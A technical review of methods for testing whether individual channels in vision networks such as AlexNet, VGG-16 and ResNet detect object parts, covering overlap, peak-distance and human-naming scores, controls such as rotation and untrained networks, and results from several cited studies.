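The best match for each of the fifteen parts was one of five channels. Channel 208 was the best match for the left eye, right eye and throat, so it is better described as a head-region channel than as an eye detector. Its error of 0.13 for an eye equals 26 pixels in a box with a 200-pixel diagonal, far more than the width of most birds' eyes. The channels had a lower error than part transfer for seven of the fifteen parts, and channel 208 was the best match for all seven.

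Another weakness of choosing the nearest channel is that the procedure always selects one, even if it is far from the part. For the tail, it selected channel 54, which missed by a third of the diagonal on average. Unlike the overlap test, the procedure has no threshold, so a tester has to add one, such as a maximum distance, before calling the selected channel a part detector.

Simon and colleagues also used the predicted positions to identify bird species. They cut out a square around each predicted part and gave a classifier the network's features for these squares and for the whole image. When boxes around the birds were supplied, the classifier was right 62.53% of the time, compared with 62.67% when it used the annotators' part positions. The localisation errors barely affected the result, so good classification from part crops is weak evidence that a channel has located the exact part.

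### Groups of channels with a stable layout

The 2014 method needs labelled parts to choose its channels, though a variant needs only boxes around the objects. Simon and Rodner (2015), in *Neural Activation Constellations*, removed the need for part labels by looking for channels whose peaks keep the same positions relative to one another. If one channel peaks on birds' heads and another on their tails, the offset between the two peaks should be similar whenever birds are photographed from the same side. A channel that responds to leaves in the background will peak at a different offset each time.

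For every image i, the model has an unknown reference point aᵢ on the object, and for every channel p it has a typical offset d_p from that point. A channel that peaks at μᵢ,p fits well if

Σᵢ ‖μᵢ,p − aᵢ − d_p‖²

is small. Neither the reference points nor the offsets are known at the start, so the algorithm alternates. It holds the reference points fixed and sets each offset to the channel's average displacement from them, keeps the ten channels with the smallest sums, recomputes the reference points from these channels, and repeats. Because a bird looks different from the front and from the side, the model allows five views per class, each with its own ten channels, and assigns each photograph to one view.

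Simon and Rodner judged the chosen channels by how much crops around their peaks helped identify bird species in CUB-200-2011. They used AlexNet and VGG-19, a deeper version of VGG-16, and fine-tuned both on bird photographs.

| Crops added to the classifier | AlexNet, % correct | VGG-19, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| no part crops | 52.20 | 71.94 |
| crops at the peaks of randomly chosen channels | 60.30 | 79.44 |
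| crops at the peaks of channels with a stable layout | 68.50 | 81.01 |

Most of the gain in VGG-19 came from adding crops around channels, regardless of which channels were used. Choosing channels with a stable layout added 8.2 percentage points in AlexNet but only 1.6 in VGG-19. On Caltech-256, a collection of images of 256 kinds of everyday object, AlexNet reached 72.39% with random channels and only slightly more, 72.57%, with selected ones.

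A stable layout doesn't show what a channel responds to. A channel that always peaks where the bird's outline meets the background could keep a steady offset without matching any named part. Simon and Rodner list their assumption that one channel corresponds to one part as a limitation, and suggest combining channels to locate parts better.

### What each score rewards

A third way to score a channel is to have people name what it responds to, as in the 2015 study of scene networks. The three approaches give high scores for different properties.

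| Score | High when | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap (IoU) | the channel's strongest activity covers the part's outline and little else | parts smaller than a cell, weak activity below the threshold, anything without a label |
| Peak distance | the channel's centre is near the labelled point | the size of the active region, second peaks, images without the part |
| Human naming | the strongest images share a theme that people can name | parts the channel misses, moderate responses |

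Peak distance suits a small part on a coarse grid, because a cell too large to overlap the part well can still be centred close to it. But a channel that responds to a whole dog may peak near the shoulder and so score well for "shoulder". The overlap test would give that channel a low score, because its active region also covers the rest of the dog.

Human naming is the only one of the three that can find a theme nobody had thought to label, but it rewards labels that are too general. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows this with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A channel is active only for the dogs and the cat. Raters who see only those three pictures will accept "pet" and "animal" equally, since both fit all three. IoU computed over images instead of pixels is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal", so the right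 label scores highest.

They turned this into two checks for scoring rules. One randomly removes half of a label's positive examples, and the other doubles their number by adding random ones. Either change should lower the score of a label that fits the channel well. They tried 18 scoring rules on vision and language models. Scores based only on the strongest inputs never changed when they added examples. IoU fell for 93.6% of channels when they removed examples and for 99.8% when they added them, so it was one of the five rules that passed.

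IoU passes these checks, but correlation between activation and label did better in another test by Oikarinen and colleagues. They scored channels whose correct label they knew, such as the outputs of a classifier's last layer, and measured how consistently each method ranked right labels above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88, IoU 0.81 and rating the strongest inputs 0.67. The researchers suspect that IoU loses information by reducing activations to "active" and "inactive", and that no single threshold suits every channel.

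*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) scores labels without such a threshold. It uses the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept activates the channel more than one without it. Among channel-concept pairs with an IoU above zero, AUC and IoU had only a small positive correlation, so the choice of score can change which label a channel receives. Oikarinen and colleagues found that this kind of AUC tends to favour labels that are too specific.

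Showing people more than the images that activate a channel most strongly can also improve human rating. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) estimates how well a description fits a channel's activity over all inputs. Showing raters a random sample would be expensive, because most images barely activate any given channel. Choosing the most informative images and correcting the estimate for that choice cut the cost by a factor of about 30.

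### Held-out images and untrained networks

A high score needs to be compared with the score the same test would give if the channel were unrelated to the part. Several controls provide this baseline, and each rules out a different explanation for the score.

Scoring on held-out images guards against choosing a channel or label that scored well by chance. The tester picks the best channel for "wheel" on one set of photographs and scores it on another. Simon and colleagues chose channels on the training photographs and measured errors on the test photographs. Network Dissection picks each channel's best label and reports its IoU on the same Broden images, but Oikarinen and colleagues recommend separate data for the two steps. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) separates them, using 80% of its Google Images pictures to confirm a label and 20% for a statistical test.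 One channel labeled "cross walk" was also active for about 29% of the pictures retrieved with other labels, which the images that activated it most strongly would not have revealed on their own.

An untrained network has the same architecture but random weights. If its channels pass as often as the trained network's, training did not create the matches. Even with random weights, some channels respond more to certain edges and colours than to others, so a channel can match tyres because they are often dark shapes with sharp edges. For this reason, Bau and colleagues included an AlexNet with random weights in their comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a study in which standard brain-scan statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish, argues that several popular newer methods for explaining networks can also produce plausible results when the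 weights are random.

### A fixed guess at the usual position

Photographers tend to centre their subjects, and cropping to an object makes the positions of its parts even more regular. In a cropped picture of a car, the wheels are near the bottom, so a rule that ignores the picture and always points there will often be close.

For the peak test, the fixed guess is the part's average position in the training images, relative to the object's box. Suppose the box is square and an eye's position varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.15 of the side, both horizontally and vertically. The fixed guess then misses by about 0.19 of the side on average, or 0.13 of the diagonal, which is the same error that channel 208 had for birds' eyes. The 0.15 is invented, and the real variation is probably larger because birds face left in some photographs and right in others. Simon and colleagues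 did not report this baseline, so their error of 0.16 doesn't show how much the channels improve on guessing each part's usual position.

For the overlap test, the same control marks the pixels where the part most often appears and uses that region in every image. Some image classifiers similarly divide every picture into a fixed grid of regions. Simon and Rodner call these regions "blind" parts, because each amounts to a detector that always returns the same location.

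### Rotating the channel axes

The most demanding control tests whether single channels are special. At each position, the last convolutional layer of AlexNet produces 256 numbers, one per channel, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with 256 axes. Any other set of 256 perpendicular axes would describe the same points equally well, and each new axis would give a new "channel" that mixes the old ones.

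Suppose two channels have the values (10, 0) on wheels and (0, 10) on grass. Rotating them by 45 degrees changes the values to (7.1, 7.1) on wheels and (−7.1, 7.1) on grass. The second new channel has the same value for both, so only the first distinguishes wheels from grass. Rotating back restores the old values, so no information is lost. In a random rotation of 256 channels, each new channel is a weighted sum of all the old ones, with a typical weight of 1/16, so a channel that was active only for wheels contributes a little to every new one.

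*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) gave reason to doubt that single channels are special. In a network trained on handwritten digits and in other networks, the images that most activated a random mixture of channels appeared to share a theme as often as the images that most activated a single channel. If this is right, a channel that matches wheels is no more remarkable than any other direction in activation space.

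Bau and colleagues tested the idea with the overlap score. They applied a random rotation to the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet trained on Places205, then repeated the procedure. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. Smaller rotations in the same direction gave intermediate counts, which fell as the rotation increased. Zhou, Bau and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on two AlexNet networks, one trained on Places365 and the other on ImageNet. The number of detectors fell in both, and by more in the Places365 network, which started with more.

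The layer is about as useful for classification after the rotation as before. The team froze AlexNet up to the pooling step after the last convolutional layer and retrained the fully connected layers from new random weights. Accuracy on Places365 was 50.3% before retraining. It rose to 51.9% with the original channels and to 51.7% with the rotated ones. A network can therefore classify about equally well with far fewer channels that match a label, so accuracy alone doesn't show how part-like the channels are.

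This is strong evidence, at least for AlexNet, against the view that any direction matches concepts as well as the original channels do. The disagreement with the 2013 result probably comes from the score. Zhou, Bau and colleagues found rotated channels for which the most strongly activating images consistently showed heads, but whose IoU over the whole data set was lower than that of the best original head channel. The 80% figure covers colours, textures, objects and scenes as well as parts, so the drop for parts alone may be different.

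*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) repeated the experiment on ResNet-50, a smaller relative of ResNet-101, and again found fewer matches after rotation. The drop disappeared in a version of ResNet-50 without the rectifier at the output of its residual blocks. In ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks a rectifier there, matches increased after rotation. A rectifier acts on each channel separately, which distinguishes the channel axes from other directions. However, both networks without it had far fewer matching channels even before rotation, so the absence of a drop doesn't mean their channels were good detectors.

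The same control works for ablation. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) compared setting one channel to zero with setting one rotated direction to zero. The damage from removing a channel was more concentrated in a few classes, but overall accuracy differed little.

### The best of many channels

A rotated layer has as many channels as the original, so both have the same number of chances to match a part by luck. When two layers differ in width, the wider one has more chances.

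Suppose a channel that has nothing to do with wheels still passes the wheel test with probability 0.001. The probability that at least one of n such channels passes is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ,

if the channels are independent.

| Channels in the layer | Example | At least one passes by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | AlexNet, last convolutional layer | 23% |
| 512 | VGG-16, conv5_3 | 40% |
| 1,024 | ResNet-101, end of conv4 | 64% |
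| 2,048 | ResNet-101, end of conv5 | 87% |

A test that seems strict for one channel will often find a false "wheel detector" in a layer, and will do so more than twice as often at the end of ResNet-101 as in VGG-16. The problem grows with the number of labels. With Broden's 234 parts and the same probability for each, about 94 parts would match at least one channel by chance in a layer of 512 channels, and about 204 would in a layer of 2,048. If each channel were compared with all 1,197 labels, about 70% of unrelated channels would match at least one.

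The value of 0.001 is only an illustration. The real probability depends on the part, the cut-off and the images. One way to estimate it is to swap the part masks between photographs and repeat the search. Channels in the same layer also tend to be similar, so the probability of at least one chance match is usually lower than the value in the table.

One experiment is evidence against chance as the main source of Network Dissection's counts. Zhou, Bau and colleagues took a version of AlexNet without the fully connected layers, widened its last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 channels, and found many more unique detectors. The number did not rise significantly further at 1,024 and 2,048 channels, whereas chance matches would have kept accumulating. The team still lists a possible bias towards large networks among the weaknesses of counting unique detectors.

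One remedy is to require a lower chance probability for each channel in wider layers. To keep the risk of any false wheel detector at 5%, that probability must be about 0.0001 for 512 channels and 0.000024 for 2,048. Another is to repeatedly draw 512 of ResNet-101's channels at random, so that both networks have the same number of chances. A simpler remedy is to pick the best-scoring channel on one set of photographs and test only that channel on a second, held-out set. Its chance of passing the second test by luck is again 0.001, whatever the width of the layer. Held-out images don't help if both sets share a regularity. For example, if every wheel stands on a road, a channel that responds to the edge of the road will pass on both.

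## How many channels respond to parts in AlexNet and VGG-16

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted how many of 105 named parts from PASCAL-Part a network's channels could detect, and how many of the 256 channels in one layer responded to at least one part. Most of their figures are for the last of AlexNet's five convolutional layers. The network had first learned to classify ImageNet photographs and was then trained further, or fine-tuned, to detect the object classes of PASCAL VOC 2012. The researchers also ran the main test on VGG-16.

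### From peaks to boxes

The team drew a box around each part outline, so a channel had to produce boxes too. Every local maximum of the channel's map, meaning a cell with a higher value than its neighbours, became one detection, with its activation as the score. There was no minimum value, so faint peaks also counted as detections but ranked low. The first version of each box was the cell's receptive field. When several boxes marked the same thing, the team removed the duplicates.

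A detection was correct if its IoU with a labelled part box was at least 0.4, and average precision (AP) summarised the ranked list of detections. Suppose the photographs contain four wheels and a channel's detections, from strongest to weakest, are right, right, wrong, right, and wrong from there on. Precision is 1 when the channel detects the first wheel, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The fourth wheel contributes 0 because the channel never detects it. AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4 = 0.69, or 69 on the study's percentage scale. False alarms lower AP most when they rank above correct detections.

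### Why a regressor adjusts the boxes

A receptive field is a poor bounding box for a part. In AlexNet's fifth layer, the field covers most of the object and is always square, and the part may be off-centre in it. If the field is 160 pixels wide and a wheel is 40 pixels wide, their intersection over union (IoU) is at most 1,600/25,600, or about 0.06, so a channel that peaks on every wheel would still fail the IoU test.

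The team therefore trained a regressor, a formula that predicts the part's box from the peak, for every pair of channel and part. Its eleven inputs are the two coordinates of the receptive field's centre and the nine activations in the 3×3 block of cells around the peak. Four weighted sums of these inputs give the predicted box's horizontal shift, vertical shift, width and height. For training, the team paired an activation with a labelled box if the centre of its receptive field lay inside that box, then found the weights that minimised the squared error, counting strong activations more. The team reasoned that a channel should count as detecting wheels if it always peaks at the same place relative to a wheel, such as its lower edge.

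Regression raised the mean AP (mAP) of the best single channel for each part from 6.1 to 19.0 over the 105 parts. It also let channels detect smaller parts such as cat ears and human hair, whereas without it they could detect only large parts such as cow torsos and bottle bodies.

Some of that gain probably has little to do with what the channels respond to. First-layer channels respond to edges and colours, and they scored zero for horse torsos without regression, yet the best of them reached an AP of 48.7 with it. Each input is a crop around one animal, so the torso is always large and near the middle, and the regressor, which is given the position of the peak, can learn roughly where the torso lies from almost any peak. The study does not compare its detectors with a fixed guess at the part's usual position, but the first layer can serve as a rough substitute for that guess.

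| Part | Best channel, layer 1 | Best channel, layer 5 | Best combination, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bottle body | 73.0 | 81.0 | 87.3 |
| horse torso | 48.7 | 65.2 | 72.3 |
| bicycle wheel | 14.2 | 57.1 | 63.2 |
| human head | 6.6 | 58.2 | 58.2 |
| cat head | 16.8 | 53.9 | 59.1 |
| cow head | 12.9 | 24.6 | 41.7 |
| horse leg | 6.3 | 23.4 | 33.0 |
| horse ear | 0.9 | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| mean of all 105 parts | 9.0 | 19.0 | 24.2 |

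From the first layer to the fifth, the best single channel's score rises by 8 points for bottle bodies and 16.5 for horse torsos, but by 43 for bicycle wheels and 52 for human heads. The results for wheels and heads are therefore much better evidence that channels detect parts, even though horse torsos and bottle bodies have higher scores.

### Combining channels with a genetic algorithm

A single channel may respond to wheels seen from the side but miss those seen at an angle, so the team also looked for groups of channels that together detect a part. They pooled the detections from all channels in each group.

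With 256 channels there are 2²⁵⁶ possible groups, so the search uses a genetic algorithm. It starts with 200 random groups of about five channels each and computes the AP of every group. High-scoring groups are more likely to become parents of the next generation. The algorithm combines channels from two parents, adds or drops a few at random, and repeats the cycle for 100 generations.

The resulting groups averaged about 19 channels and reached an mAP of 24.2. When the team instead chose the same number of channels for each part by highest individual score, mAP was 18.8, slightly below that of the best single channel. The top channels tend to detect the same wheels, and each adds its own false alarms. Using all 256 channels together gave an mAP of only 9.2. The search seems reliable, since ten runs for car wheels from different random starts gave almost identical AP, around 39.4.

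The middle columns of the table matter more than the last one for judging single channels. The study gives individual figures for 27 of its 105 parts. Ten of these exceed an AP of 30 with a group of channels, but only seven do with the best single channel. Cow heads and horse legs are among the parts that need a group to exceed 30. For human heads and hair, the algorithm could not improve on a single channel.

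### Why 34 parts pass one test and 71 another

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted a part as detected if its best group of fifth-layer channels exceeded an AP of 30, a threshold they call generous. Of the 105 parts, 34 passed. They also counted the parts for which the group detected more than half of the labelled instances, however many false alarms it produced, and 71 passed.

False alarms explain the gap. Suppose a group finds 60 of 100 tails but also marks 340 other places. Its recall is 60%, well above the limit, but only 15% of its detections are correct. If precision stayed at 15% throughout the ranking, AP would be 0.6 × 15 = 9. For at least 37 parts, the channels similarly respond to most instances of the part but also to many other things. Since every local maximum counts as a detection, the recall test also favours channels with many peaks.

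The figure of 71 is evidence that some channels respond to a given part, and the figure of 34 comes closer to showing that they respond to little else. Even the 34 doesn't show that a channel responds only to its part, because the test for cow heads used only crops of cows. Some groups did well on both measures, finding about 80% of bicycle wheels, car doors and dog heads. The groups for cat eyes and horse ears did badly on both.

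### Part size and usefulness

A part's relative size and its AP have a correlation of 0.7, but there are exceptions, such as wheels and human heads, which the team explains by their usefulness for recognition. They measured usefulness by blacking out every pixel of a part and recording how far the network's score for the correct class fell. The measure is imperfect because the outline of the missing part stays visible. Doors and wheels mattered most for cars, and windows for buses. The torso mattered more for horses and cows than for cats and dogs, perhaps because pet photographs are often close-ups of the head.

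Usefulness had a correlation of 0.65 with AP, and Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that useful parts emerge much more than others. But usefulness also had a correlation of 0.87 with size, as one would expect when a large part leaves a large black hole. The three correlations together allow a check. With size held constant, the correlation between usefulness and AP is

(0.65 − 0.7 × 0.87) / √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.87²)) ≈ 0.12.

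Because the published 0.7 is rounded, this value could be anywhere between about 0 and 0.2. Across all the parts, then, usefulness adds little to what size already predicts. Wheels and heads are still striking exceptions, but the general rule is weaker than the study suggests.

### AlexNet and VGG-16 with different training

The team repeated the search for the best groups in several networks. The columns show mAP for AlexNet's third, fourth and fifth convolutional layers, and for the last layer of each of VGG-16's third, fourth and fifth blocks.

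| Network | Training | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet classification | 20.0 | 21.5 | 23.2 |
| AlexNet | the same, then detection | 19.1 | 21.1 | 24.2 |
| AlexNet | detection only | 14.5 | 16.2 | 18.2 |
| AlexNet | scene classification | 17.5 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet classification | 12.4 | 19.6 | 22.1 |
| VGG-16 | the same, then detection | 12.9 | 21.5 | 26.1 |

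VGG-16 scored 1.1 points below AlexNet when both networks had been trained only to classify ImageNet photographs, and 1.9 points above it after fine-tuning for detection. Greater depth therefore doesn't reliably bring more part-like channels. VGG-16 scored lower before fine-tuning even though its last convolutional layer has 512 channels, twice as many as AlexNet's, which gives the genetic algorithm more to choose from. Each figure comes from one trained copy of a network, so a gap of about a point may not mean much in either direction.

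Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute VGG-16's lead after fine-tuning to its better performance rather than its depth. This doesn't fit well with the figures for the ImageNet classifiers, where VGG-16 also performs better but has no lead. A simpler explanation for part of the rise is that fine-tuning used the same PASCAL photographs as the part test, along with ground-truth boxes that bring objects to a common frame, whereas the classifiers had learned from ImageNet. It is unclear why this would help VGG-16 by 4.0 points and AlexNet by only 1.0.

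A claim that VGG has more part detectors than AlexNet is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the training and the layer. VGG-16 scores far lower at the end of its third block than AlexNet does at its third layer. VGG-16 has six more convolutional layers after that point, while AlexNet has two, and part-like responses seem to develop later in the deeper network. The training task matters at least as much as the architecture. AlexNet scores 5.1 points lower when trained to recognise scenes than when trained on ImageNet's object classes.

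### What people saw in 256 channels

PASCAL-Part doesn't label every part, so a channel with a low score might still respond to an unlabelled one. The team therefore used human judges to count the channels that match any part, labelled or not.

Each question paired one of the 256 fifth-layer channels of the fine-tuned AlexNet with one of 16 object classes, for a total of 4,096 questions. The judge saw the ten images of that class with the channel's highest activations, with the active areas highlighted, and decided whether these areas covered the same thing in at least seven of the ten. If so, the judge typed its name and marked it as a part, as background or as something else. Two experts each judged half of the classes.

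On average, 7% of the channels for each class, or 18 of 256, matched a semantic part. Another 3% matched background such as grass or road. A further 10% matched something else, mostly colours and textures, but also pieces of parts, several parts together, or a strip where a part meets the background. The judges found no consistent theme for 78%.

The 7% is an average over classes, so more than 18 channels in the layer may match a part in at least one class. A channel can match a part in cats and none in buses. Some channels matched the same part in several classes, such as the wheels of both cars and bicycles. The channel that responds to wheels, legs and paws in different classes would count as a part match three times.

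Each expert also judged one class from the other's half, and the two gave the same answer to 79% of these shared questions. If the shared classes had the average mix of answers, with "no theme" chosen 78% of the time, two people answering at random in those proportions would agree on about 62% of questions, including about 61% where both answered "no theme". The agreement beyond chance is then (79 − 62)/(100 − 62), or a little under half of what was possible. The finding that most channels are unnameable should hold despite this disagreement, but the exact figure of 7% might not.

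The 59 labelled parts that the judges found include 24 of the 34 that passed the detection test. Most of the other ten are missing because of the choice of words. Four were animal torsos, for which the judges preferred narrower names such as "belly" and "back", and four were sides of vehicles, which hardly count as parts. The judges also named 29 parts that PASCAL-Part doesn't label, including bicycle spokes, bottle necks and car grilles.

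### Which channels the classification depends on

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used ablation to find the channels that matter for recognition: they set one channel's map to zero, ran the rest of the network as usual, and recorded the change in the score of the correct class. For channel j, the importance for a class with images I is

δⱼ = (1/|I|) Σᵢ (sᵢ − sᵢʲ),

where sᵢ is the normal score for image i and sᵢʲ the score without the channel. They called a channel discriminative for the class if its δ exceeded twice the standard deviation of δ over the 256 channels. On average, 9 channels per class passed.

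That number depends heavily on the cut-off. If the values of δ were Gaussian noise centred on zero, about 6 of 256 would still exceed two standard deviations. Removing channels in groups gives better evidence. The average class score was 69.2 with all channels. It fell by 48.6 without the nine or so discriminative channels, and by 28.8 without the other 247. A small set of channels clearly accounts for much of the score for each class, although the rest also contribute substantially.

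The human answers then showed what these channels respond to.

| Channels match | All channels | Discriminative channels |
|---|---|---|
| a semantic part | 7% | 40% |
| background | 3% | 4% |
| something else | 10% | 30% |
| no consistent theme | 78% | 18% |

The match with parts rises almost sixfold. This may explain why earlier researchers, who looked at a few striking examples, believed parts were common in these networks. It also supports the idea that the network uses some part-like channels to recognise objects.

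However, most channels that match a part are not among those whose removal does the most damage. About 18 channels per class match a part, but only about four of them are among the nine most discriminative (40 per cent of nine). The other 14 or so may still contribute, perhaps alongside channels that serve the same function, but a match with a part is a weak guide to a channel's importance. More than half of the discriminative channels match something other than a part, or nothing that the judges could name. For bicycles, several responded only to a section of the wheel, such as its bottom edge.

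### Another score for the same kind of layer

Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, wanted to train networks whose channels do match parts, and measured ordinary AlexNet and VGG-16 for comparison. Their test starts like Network Dissection, by keeping the highest 0.5% of a channel's activations. But instead of adding up areas over all images, it gives a verdict on each image: the channel matches part k there if the IoU of its active region with the part exceeds 0.2. The score of channel f is

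P_f = maxₖ (share of the images showing part k in which the IoU exceeds 0.2),

and the layer's score is the average of P_f over all its channels. A channel whose best part is the head, and which overlaps it well enough in 60 of 100 images with heads, scores 0.6.

Ordinary VGG-16 scored 0.495 and AlexNet 0.348 on six kinds of animal from PASCAL-Part. VGG-16's score means that its average channel overlapped its best-matching part in about half of the images that showed the part, not that half of its channels are part detectors.

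The IoU limit is five times the 0.04 used in Network Dissection, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as much stricter, but the test is easier in other respects. They merged eyes, ears and nose into "head", and neck and torso into "torso", which left each animal with four or five large parts. They also cropped the photographs to the animal. If a torso fills 40% of such a crop and a channel's active region is a disc inside the torso that covers 15% of the crop, the IoU is 0.15/0.40 = 0.375, and the channel passes. Images without the part don't count toward the score, so a channel's score for horse legs doesn't drop if it also responds to table legs.

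Training also changed the result a great deal here. The 0.495 comes from networks that were each trained to tell one animal from random other images. When VGG-16 was trained to tell all six animals apart, its ordinary channels scored 0.710 or 0.723, depending on the training loss. Part of this rise may come from the scoring, which in the six-animal case used only the animal that activated each channel most. Two other VGG networks, VGG-M and VGG-S, scored 0.357 and 0.257 in the single-animal setting. The VGG-S score was well below AlexNet's.

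### Training each channel towards one part

Zhang and colleagues modified the top convolutional layer and added another convolutional layer above it. In both layers, an extra term in the training loss rewards each channel for having one compact peak, and only on images of one category. The method uses no part labels.

The loss compares each n×n channel map with a set of templates. There is one template for every cell μ, which describes the ideal map for a part at that cell. Apart from a constant factor, its value at cell (i, j) is

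max(1 − 4d/n, −1),

where d is the number of horizontal and vertical steps from (i, j) to μ. On a 14×14 grid, the template is 1 at the peak, 0.71 one step away and 0.14 three steps away. From the fourth step on it is negative, and from the seventh it stays at −1. One more template is −1 everywhere and stands for images without the part.

To measure the fit, one multiplies map and template cell by cell and adds up the products. A map with a single value of 10 fits the template centred on it with 10. A map with two values of 5, seven steps apart, fits the template centred on either of them with 5 − 5 = 0. The fit determines the probability p(x|T) of map x under template T, and the loss for the channel is the negative mutual information between maps and templates:

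Loss = −Σ_T p(T) Σₓ p(x|T) log [p(x|T) / p(x)].

Mutual information is high when it is clear which template a map belongs to. Training therefore pushes the channel towards one peak in images of the category that activates it most, and towards no activation in images of other categories.

In addition to the loss, a mask multiplies each map by the template centred on its highest cell and sets negative results to zero. On a 14×14 grid, at most 25 of the 196 cells are nonzero afterwards.

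| Network | Ordinary channels | Modified channels |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 | 0.654 |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 | 0.770 |
| VGG-M | 0.357 | 0.708 |
| VGG-S | 0.257 | 0.390 |

The rise is large in every network, but the loss may not account for all of it. The modified channels are scored on their maps after masking, and a mask that deletes distant activity makes a compact match more likely even without the loss. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), an extended version of the work, added a network with the mask but without the loss. The paper doesn't report this network's overlap score, but it does report location instability, which is how much the distance between a channel's peak and a landmark such as the head varies from image to image, as a fraction of the image diagonal. This variation is small if a channel always peaks on the shoulder.

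Ordinary VGG-16 had an instability of 0.139. Adding another ordinary layer reduced it to 0.125, the mask alone reduced it to 0.094, and the mask and loss together reduced it to 0.096, so the loss gave no further improvement. In the first of the two modified layers, however, instability was 0.134 with the mask alone and 0.126 with both. The loss also raised the share of a channel's activation that lay inside the mask's area, measured before masking, from 0.370 to 0.566. The loss therefore changes what the channels do, but it is unknown how much of the rise from 0.495 to 0.770 it accounts for.

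The modified channels are also spread unevenly across the animal's parts. When Zhang and colleagues named the parts by hand, 75% of the channels in the horse network matched the torso, and 56% of those in the cat network matched the eyes. A network can therefore have a high average score even if its channels cover few different parts. Shen and colleagues, including Quanshi Zhang, later pointed out that the method can only represent parts that fill a ball-like area, so its templates suit a tail or a long leg badly.

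The effect on accuracy varied. For VGG-16 on the PASCAL animals, accuracy at telling one animal from other images fell from 98.66% to 95.39%, more than tripling the errors. Accuracy at telling the six animals apart rose from 89.71% to 91.60% with one training loss and from 97.97% to 98.50% with another. Part-like channels need not make a classifier worse, at least with six categories. If each of 512 channels served only one category, about half of ImageNet's 1,000 categories would have no channel. The method also assumes that categories share no parts, so it would penalize a channel that responds to the wheels of both cars and bicycles, which Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found in ordinary AlexNet.

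### How far the favourable settings limit the conclusions

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues cropped the photographs to the right object and used the network's own training photographs. They also fitted the regressors, selected the groups and computed the final scores on the same photographs. Some parts have little more than ten examples, and eleven weights per output can fit a dozen examples closely whatever the channel responds to. The scores would probably be lower on new photographs.

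These generous settings strengthen the study's main conclusion. If only 34 of 105 parts pass with so much help, it is very hard to defend the claim that these networks have a detector for most named parts. But 34 is not a strict upper limit on what the channels represent, because an IoU of 0.4 is demanding for a small part on a coarse grid, and a regressor built from weighted sums can't follow a tail that changes shape and direction. The same settings are more of a problem when the study compares networks, because they favour the fine-tuned ones.

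Zhang and colleagues improved on this by scoring networks on separate test images, but their large merged parts and tight crops, by contrast, raise the score. They also didn't test shuffled labels or an untrained network, so it's unclear how high the score would be by chance. The 0.495 for VGG-16 is therefore weak evidence that its channels match parts, and it doesn't necessarily contradict the 7% from the human test. The comparison between ordinary and modified channels is more reliable because both were tested on the same images and parts, apart from the help that the mask gives. All six categories are animals, so the study provides no evidence about wheels, doors or windows.

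Neither study tested a residual network. Zhang and colleagues excluded these networks, arguing that skip connections usually make a single channel map contain the patterns of several channels.

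## How VGG-16 and residual networks compare

None of the well-known part tests scores the channels of both VGG-16 and ResNet-101 individually against the same part labels. Less prominent work may contain such a comparison, but most of the evidence comes from two related networks, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152. Both have the same kind of residual block and the same number of channels at the end of each stage as ResNet-101. They differ mainly in depth. The third stage has 6 blocks in ResNet-50, 23 in ResNet-101 and 36 in ResNet-152. ResNet-101's results may fall between those of the other two, but this is a guess, because a change of training alone can alter what a network's channels respond to.

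### Unique detectors in Network Dissection

Zhou and colleagues used Network Dissection to compare the last convolutional layers of five architectures, with separate copies trained on ImageNet and on scene photographs. ResNet-152 had the most unique detectors. DenseNet-161 came second and VGG-16 third, ahead of GoogLeNet and AlexNet. But VGG-16 had the most unique detectors per channel.

Together, the two rankings show that ResNet-152 has more unique detectors than VGG-16, but fewer than four times as many, in a layer four times as wide. Let R be the number of unique detectors in ResNet-152 and V the number in VGG-16. The first ranking means that R > V. The second means that R/2,048 < V/512, so R < 4V.

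Both rankings use totals across all of Broden's labels, not just parts. The paper presents these totals as bar charts, and its text gives no numbers for parts for either kind of training. Parts probably make up a small fraction. In the scene-trained AlexNet whose labels workers checked, 114 of the interpretable channels in the last layer matched objects, 21 matched scenes and 16 matched parts. If ResNet-152 has a similar mix, its lead could come entirely from objects and scenes, and it could even have fewer part detectors than VGG-16.

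The total number of unique detectors can mislead, because a network can evidently gain unique detectors overall while losing part detectors. Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, which the team attributes to the many objects in a scene. But the earlier 2015 study of scene networks found fewer part channels after scene training, and AlexNet's part detection score in Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' tests was also lower after scene training.

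Chance differences between training runs probably don't explain the ranking. Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet three times from different random weights and got similar numbers of detectors each time. But adding batch normalisation to AlexNet significantly reduced the number of detectors, although accuracy rose from about 50.0% to 50.5%. ResNet-152 has batch normalisation and the original VGG-16 does not, so VGG-16's higher ratio may have little to do with its lack of shortcuts.

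### Counts and shares

A count and a share can rank the same two layers in opposite order. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Narrow layer | Wide layer |
|---|---|---|
| Channels | 512 | 2,048 |
| Channels that match a part | 40 | 80 |
| Share of channels that match a part | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| Different parts matched | 30 | 45 |
| Different parts divided by channels | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| Expected matches among 512 channels drawn at random | 40 | 20 |

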